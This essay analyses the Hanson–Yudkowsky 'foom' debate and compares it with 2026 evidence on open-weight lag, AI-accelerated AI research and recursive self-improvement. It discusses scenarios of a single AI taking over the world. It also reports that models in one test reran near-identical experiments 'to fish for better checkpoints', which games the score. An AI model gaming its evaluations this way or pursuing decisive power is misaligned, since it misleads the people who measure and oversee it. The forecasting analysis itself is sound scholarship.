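Even a powerful insight gives its discoverers little advantage if everyone else soon learns it. In November 2008, Hanson listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. Leaks, shared standards and reliance on other firms narrow it, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices widens it. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added some conditions of his own, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input.

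At Jane Street, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how these conditions would apply to AI. Hanson said that a software company in Silicon Valley accepts that departing employees will take its secrets with them, because it learns other firms' secrets the same way. Yudkowsky called this "a lesser form of publication". He said that firms either publish their innovations or keep them to themselves, and that he knew of no three trading firms that shared all their innovations only with one another. Hanson replied that firms try to keep secrets and fail. Yudkowsky thought they could succeed by spending more. Hanson asked why they didn't, and Yudkowsky gave the National Security Agency as an example of an organization that did.

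The NSA shows that a large, well-funded organization can keep secrets, which gives Yudkowsky some support, but it is very different from a few programmers in a basement. Hanson allowed that in a total war a country would be wise to keep a technology with strong military uses to itself. Otherwise he thought secrecy usually did a group more harm than good, because the group would lose the improvements that others would have made. Programming languages with many users improve faster for this reason. Yudkowsky guessed that Jane Street used a proprietary language, but an audience member said it was esoteric, not proprietary.

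Hanson's argument about leaks is hard to reconcile with his argument about content. A listener suggested that one key idea would leak more easily than a vast database of linked knowledge, which an employee can't carry to a new job in his head. If content matters most, the leader's advantage may be in what is hardest to copy. Hanson replied that the balance of insights between teams is what counts. One team may have thirty insights that its rivals lack, but the rivals will have thirty others, so neither side gets far ahead. When only one idea matters, a single team is more likely to have it alone for a time.

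Hanson also argued that shared standards would help rivals catch up. In 2008 Yudkowsky had argued that two AIs of different designs could each form a concept of an apple and still be unable to exchange it, because they would in effect think in different languages. Hanson answered that most new technologies start out in many forms and then settle on a few, as cars did. He expected paying customers to push AI developers to standardize too, whatever academic researchers preferred.

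### The exception Hanson volunteered

Hanson himself described brain emulation as a case that "fits much more of his [Yudkowsky's] concerns". To emulate a brain, a team needs a good scan, an accurate model of how brain cells behave, and enough computing power. An emulation is useful only if it is correct, so Hanson compared the breakthrough to decoding a signal from aliens, which sounds like noise until somebody finds the code and then reveals one technological secret after another. The danger depends on which of the three technologies comes last.

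| Last to arrive | What Hanson expected |
|---|---|
| Computing power | The first emulations are expensive to run, so the first team gains no huge economic power |
| Scanning | A large consortium forms to pay for the final scan, which makes a sudden lead less of a threat |
| Modelling | Nobody can easily predict the date, and the first team may be able to run many copies cheaply |

Hanson thought a sudden lead was relatively unlikely because he expected computing to still be expensive when the other necessary technologies were ready. Yudkowsky replied that the first team could still absorb the contents of a brain very quickly.

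In "Emulations Go Foom", his post of 22 November 2008, Hanson assumed that investors would expect the first emulations to be expensive. He expected dozens of groups to start work once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, with the leader hardly more than a year ahead. At most, he thought, the leading nation might dominate the world as Britain once did. By 2011 he had made a real concession, treating the high cost of computing as a condition that might not hold.

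Carl Shulman had already criticized the 2008 version, pointing out that the first team could copy its best engineers and set them to work on better emulations. In his model, d*s*/d*t* = *h*·*e*(*s*), where *s* is the number of researcher-years spent on the design, *h* is the amount of hardware, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run, which rises as the design improves. Shulman argued that steady doubling requires *e* to have a very specific form, and that ten times more hardware would cause an immediate explosion. But if *e* rises in proportion to *s*, then *s* doubles at regular intervals with any amount of hardware, and ten times the hardware only makes those intervals ten times shorter. That would still be a large advantage if rivals couldn't buy as much. Hanson replied mainly to Shulman's warnings about war and conquest, which he said sounded like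 "crazy paranoid rants".

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky raised another of Shulman's arguments, that a company whose emulations ran 10% faster would soon control the whole market. Hanson said that even being twice as good at one thing is seldom such a large advantage. Yudkowsky had just mentioned a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the worst still took ten years to go out of business. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson was right "in real life", but said this was only because markets are inefficient.

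### What became of UberTool and the sixty doublings

In 2008, Hanson had used an imaginary company, UberTool, to discuss loops in which one tool helps to improve a second, which helps to improve a third, which helps to improve the first. He thought such bursts of improvement usually ran out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth of the world economy. UberTool did not come up at Jane Street, where Hanson spoke instead of Bond villains and of Captain Nemo, who invents a whole submarine technology with a few helpers on an island. Yudkowsky replied, "We are not restricted to fictional examples," mentioning the rise of human intelligence.

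Hanson's 2008 example of Douglas Engelbart's team was better evidence because the team was real. He had argued that even traveling through time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart little, since good tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. The team's failure shows that understanding where a technology is going isn't enough to take it over, though it can't show that every such team will fail.

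Hanson also dropped an estimate he had made in 2008. In "What Core Argument?" (10 December 2008), he had guessed that a basement AI would have to grow by over "twenty orders of magnitude" in about a week, "or sixty doublings". Twenty orders of magnitude is actually about 66 doublings (20 / log₁₀ 2 ≈ 66.4), or one every two and a half hours for a week.

Yudkowsky objected that such growth in a week didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He imagined some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude (only about 7 to 20 doublings) before nanotechnology, and more after it. Hanson explained that he was measuring total capacity to do things, roughly as economists measure output. He argued that because the world has roughly ten orders of magnitude of people, anything able to overpower them all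 must be about ten orders of magnitude more capable than one person, and the AI would start out far below one person.

Hanson's explanation makes the figure less arbitrary, but it assumes that an AI must match everybody's combined output before it can take over. An AI with a decisive weapon might not need a large economy, just as a small army can conquer a much richer country. At Jane Street he still compared one box with the whole world, but he didn't try to quantify the comparison.

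### Reference class tennis

Hanson and Yudkowsky had also disagreed about method in their 2008 posts, and they still disagreed after the debate. Hanson compared an AI explosion to earlier jumps in growth, while Yudkowsky compared it to the origin of life and the rise of human intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that calling all of these "singularities" came close to assuming Hanson's conclusion. He trusted past cases when people had seen many similar ones, but thought they had to reason about causes when something was really new. For example, he thought it would be a mistake to extend a trend in computer chips into a future where the engineers think a million times faster. Hanson said he was applying what economists had already tested, not relying on loose resemblance.

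Hanson had also tried to test Yudkowsky's ideas. In June 2008 he took Yudkowsky to be predicting that the largest jumps in growth came with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson found that the main events in the fossil record fitted this poorly, and that writing did not cause farming. Yudkowsky denied having made such a prediction. He said he was interested in how fast evolution finds better designs, and that population can be a bad measure of that. For example, wolves that hunt better but eat more may replace the old wolves and yet be fewer. This is a fair reply, but it left Hanson without a measurement that could have counted against the theory.

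In June 2012 Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side offers its favourite comparison and then refuses to discuss anything else. He wrote that farming and industry were Hanson's "one true analogy". He preferred his conversations with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which they tried to work out what a particular kind of AI would do if somebody built it.

Hanson answered in February 2013, in "Foom Debate, Again", which he and Yudkowsky also reprint. He denied believing in one true analogy or in a law that forces each transition to resemble the last. The three transitions gave only a "useful, if weak, data-driven prior", meaning a starting estimate that better evidence could change. They suggested that such events are rare, that their gains had spread more and more equally, and that better ways of sharing innovations had caused them. He granted that AIs able to redesign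 their own minds would be new, but said that dozens of new factors had appeared over the last few million years and overall growth had jumped only three times.

Hanson had never claimed to be very certain that the series would continue. In 2008 he put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. He also sometimes counted four transitions, adding the first animal brains, although at Jane Street he mentioned three. Even three declining gains for first movers would be weak evidence of a pattern, because three gains with no pattern would fall in declining order one time in six. Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, objects similarly to forecasts of this kind, asking how two transitions in human history can establish a series. Ege Erdil replied that nobody can simply assume that present growth will continue either, so any forecast needs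 some kind of model.

Yudkowsky had even fewer cases, and he admitted on stage that nearly all of this was "reasoning from one sample in one way or another". Life and human intelligence are also poor models for a basement project. In the human case, the winner was a whole species, and it took a very long time to win. A commenter on *History of Transition Inequality* suggested another comparison for AI, "genetic takeovers", such as the spread of DNA from what was probably a single organism to all known life. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he found the category hard to understand because the commenter was using "genetic" as a metaphor.

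Hanson explained the pattern by whether others could copy the first movers. In his account, early humans won nearly everything because their rivals couldn't copy them, while the first farmers won much less because others could. An AI might therefore leave people as far behind as early humans left their rivals, but it would not gain such a lead over another AI project that could learn what it had done.

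## The points on which they parted, and the evidence since 2011

Midway through the evening, Yudkowsky divided the dispute into two questions, "Does that potential exist?" and "Is that potential centralized?" To explain the first, he asked how much smarter than a person an agent could be, and whether such an agent could take over if it were teleported into the present. The second depended on who would build such agents, in what order, and whether the builders would trade insights or hide them as a financial firm does.

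Hanson readily agreed that a mind like Yudkowsky's could be vastly more powerful with more in it, but he expected the additions to be a great many small pieces, and said that in that case architecture "is kind of—content". Yudkowsky thought the likelihood of foom depended partly on how far minds could surpass the human brain. If no design could beat the brain, he said, foom would go "out the window", but if a mind could produce knowledge millions of times faster, it became much more plausible that one basement project would get ahead of the others.

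### Speed and locality

Late in the debate, a listener raised this link. He imagined a machine going from a tenth as effective as people to ten times as effective at tasks such as making better AI, and asked whether a local outcome was more likely if that took less time. Yudkowsky said yes. Hanson first asked whether one machine was improving itself or all the world's machines were improving together. He then said that only relative speed mattered, since a year would be a long time in an economy that doubled every month.

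An economy that doubles monthly grows about 4,000-fold in a year, while the machine improves a hundredfold, so rivals would have ample time and resources to catch up. An economy that doubles every 15 years grows less than 5% in the same year. The listener objected that the economy probably wouldn't be doubling monthly by then, at least not because of AI. Hanson then agreed that a faster passage makes a local outcome more likely, with other speeds held constant.

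He also described a world in which machines get 1% better every day and everybody shares the improvements. They would be about 38 times better after a year and 100 times better after 15 months, with no team in the lead. A team that doubled its machine's ability by itself would be only 70 days ahead of this shared progress. The outcome therefore depends on how long the passage takes compared with how long rivals need to catch up. If rivals are three months behind, a project that needs one month will finish before they catch up, but one that needs two years will have competitors for nearly all of that time.

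Figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, give a rough idea of the first of these times. METR measures how long various tasks take people, and then how long a task AI models can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed that length doubling every four months. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about 27 months. Task length is a crude measure of ability, and the pace could quicken. But 27 months is several times longer than most current estimates of how far competitors lag.

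### Few insights or much content

AI developed in a way that neither man had described. The leading systems are now language models, large neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Nearly all use some version of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A few pages are enough to describe it, and the same design can learn translation, programming and law.

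This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view that a few general insights can produce large gains in capability. He told Hanson in the debate that the content argument held only if there was "no master trick to learning or producing content". Predicting text with a transformer is close to such a trick.

But it does very little without vast amounts of text and computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. A processor doing 100 billion operations a second would need almost seven million years to do that many. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky said he didn't think AI was a matter of "throw warm computers at the problem", and that it needed good methods and well-chosen researchers. Four days later, Hanson wrote that superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content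 and computational resources", with general architecture a minor addition. Hanson's account describes how language models became capable better than anything Yudkowsky said that evening.

Neither man was describing language models, however. Hanson had expected AI projects to import Cyc's hand-entered knowledge, but language models learned from ordinary writing. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would learn from the Internet, much as language models do, but it had to understand what it read from the start, whereas language models learn to understand by reading.

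Yudkowsky was also unimpressed by software that nobody understands. When a listener asked about such software, he mentioned people who are "very impressed" that a neural network can learn to do something without anyone knowing how, as if their ignorance made the network work better. Developers still can't explain most of what goes on inside their models. This weakens one part of his scenario, in which the AI can read and replace any piece of itself. A language model has no cleanly separated modules to swap, so improving it usually means more training, which takes time and a lot of hardware.

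In October 2017, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Within days it was stronger than the version that had beaten a champion. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side, because the program had a simpler architecture than its predecessors and played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson replied that a general mind needs a great many tools, and that one excellent tool for a well-defined game is little evidence of how many. Language models have since turned out not to fit either view fully. They depend heavily on human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did not need, but one network does many jobs for which Hanson expected separate tools.

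DeepMind's AlphaFold is better evidence for Hanson. In 2020 it learned to predict the shapes of most proteins with high accuracy. Yudkowsky had imagined his basement AI doing this early on, but AlphaFold is a specialized program with no general intelligence, and DeepMind later released it for others to use. But nobody is close to the whole-brain emulation that Hanson expected to come first.

### One project or several

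Yudkowsky had compared AI projects to separate species, but today's projects have much more in common. They use similar architectures and training methods, and some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a network learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run or modify the models.

These open-weight models let us measure how quickly others catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as each open-weight model and the day that open-weight model's weights became public.

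| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

Open models' lag grows until the next open release. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and still led the open-weight models. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, gives about 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The gap may be wider than these figures suggest, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

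The leading closed laboratories are closer still to each other. In Epoch AI's scores for models released between February and April 2026, the best from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all fell between 155 and 159.4. Eight points correspond to about four months, so the gap between the highest and lowest is roughly two months, and the margins of error overlap. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models some of their colleagues' real work, including graphic design and research planning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65%. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky said that the history of technology was full of teams getting far ahead. The record in AI so far supports Hanson, who answered that they did so only on relatively narrow things.

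As Raschka points out, all these comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who stresses that companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones and guesses that they use their AIs with something like 10,000 times more computing than outsiders do. Yudkowsky expected a secret lead, and public scores can't rule one out, but they do show that rivals have repeatedly matched the leaders' releases within months.

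The cost of training has made it less plausible that a small project in a basement could compete, but it hasn't stopped followers from nearly matching the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about a quarter as much computing as GPT-4, yet it scored 148 to GPT-4's 126. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 with perhaps eleven times as much computing as Kimi K2.5, although Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's computing speculative. A company that follows a few months behind can apparently save a great deal of money. But even Kimi K2.5 took nearly 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the competitors are a limited number of well-funded companies, most of them in the United States and China.

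That falls well between the local extreme of one team in a basement and the global extreme of an economy in which everyone shares the gains. It doesn't settle the motion, because a few companies with similar models could still together control most of the world.

### AI as an AI researcher

In February 2013, Hanson wrote that economists' knowledge of growth should guide thinking about AI "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, published the same year, Yudkowsky tried to explain what such growth would depend on. He wanted researchers to study the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He took human evolution as a hint that these returns don't fall quickly, because brains had kept improving without needing ever larger amounts of natural selection.

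The nuclear pile he mentioned at Jane Street is a simple model of this. Suppose each improvement leads to *k* further improvements of the same size. If *k* is less than 1, one outside improvement eventually produces a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) improvements, including itself. When *k* is ½, progress is twice as fast as it would be without the feedback, and stays that way. The total grows without limit only if *k* reaches 1. AI can therefore speed up AI research a good deal without causing an explosion.

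METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. For the assessment, a small team spent eleven weeks studying internal company data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's central estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

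Hanson argued on stage that decades of computers had not transformed economic growth, because innovation depended more on having good ideas and trying them out. Yudkowsky replied that those computers had been running spreadsheets, not anything like the brain's algorithm. METR's result supports his reply, at least within one company. But different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

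Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be getting much more than twice as much done. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better software. If each used to contribute half, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Cotra allows for a range of two to three, and assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally to software, so that software progress is proportional to √(labour × computing). With computing fixed, labour has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find, so she settles on about ten. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve.

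If better models speed up research further, *k* could rise to 1 or beyond, and Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her estimate depends heavily on the assumed formula. Thomas Kwa, whose colleagues at METR partly disagree with him, argues that a large rise in Anthropic's code output may speed up research by much less. If half of a project's time goes on work that AI can't speed up, making the other half instantaneous only doubles the pace.

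Direct tests have given more modest results. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had them try to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 did as well in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times over the older model. The pilot covered only one task.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI could make a discovery by itself. They gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked for a new training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after allowing for its slower training, apparently by reusing older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments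 until chance improved their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two further cases in which agents took on the main questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering but failed at the research. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations for its staff, the staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

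These failures are compatible with a doubling at Anthropic, where people choose the questions and can use unreleased models. They suggest AI is speeding up the parts of research that are easy to check, while people still supply much of the judgment. If so, *k* is probably well below 1, though AI's judgment may improve too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

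Locality depends partly on whether the leader speeds up more than its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. If Anthropic kept improving at 1.9 times the old pace while everyone else managed 1.4, each year it would gain on them by half a year of progress at the old pace, which they would need about four months to make up. After a few years, the lead would be substantial. But METR suggested the difference might come from understated scores for Anthropic's earlier models, or from other companies tuning theirs more closely to benchmarks.

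Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about whether firms can keep secrets, and Anthropic is trying to. Its rivals' recent scores suggest that secrecy has not yet delayed them much, although the most valuable secrets may be too new to have affected those scores.

### Later judgments

In discussions published in 2021, Yudkowsky said that deep learning had produced general abilities earlier than he had argued to Hanson, before any AI was rewriting itself. He thought reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own view was. He has a good case on generality, but the same development supports Hanson on locality, because one team has less to discover in secret when a widely known method works with enough text and computing.

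In June 2023 the blogger 1a3orn reviewed the predictions from the 2008 exchange that could be checked before superintelligence arrived. He gave Yudkowsky credit for dismissing Cyc, but judged that Hanson had probably done a little better overall. He thought the result could range from a tie to a clear win for Hanson, depending on the weight given to each topic. The comparison covers only side predictions, since nobody had tested the central one, and it came before the acceleration that METR measured.

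Hanson had not changed his mind by 2023. In a post that year, he again described foom as depending on a chain of unlikely assumptions, including that one AI would find a far better way to improve itself than anyone else had, and that its owners would not notice what was happening.

METR's findings in 2026 moved many forecasters towards faster timelines. Mowshowitz was not surprised by them, but notes that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

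Yudkowsky's warnings no longer depend on a small project building the AI in a basement. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, tell a story in which the dangerous AI comes from a company with a huge amount of computing power. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whichever group built it. A close race between several companies would have supported Hanson's position at Jane Street, but on their view it is no reason to feel safer.
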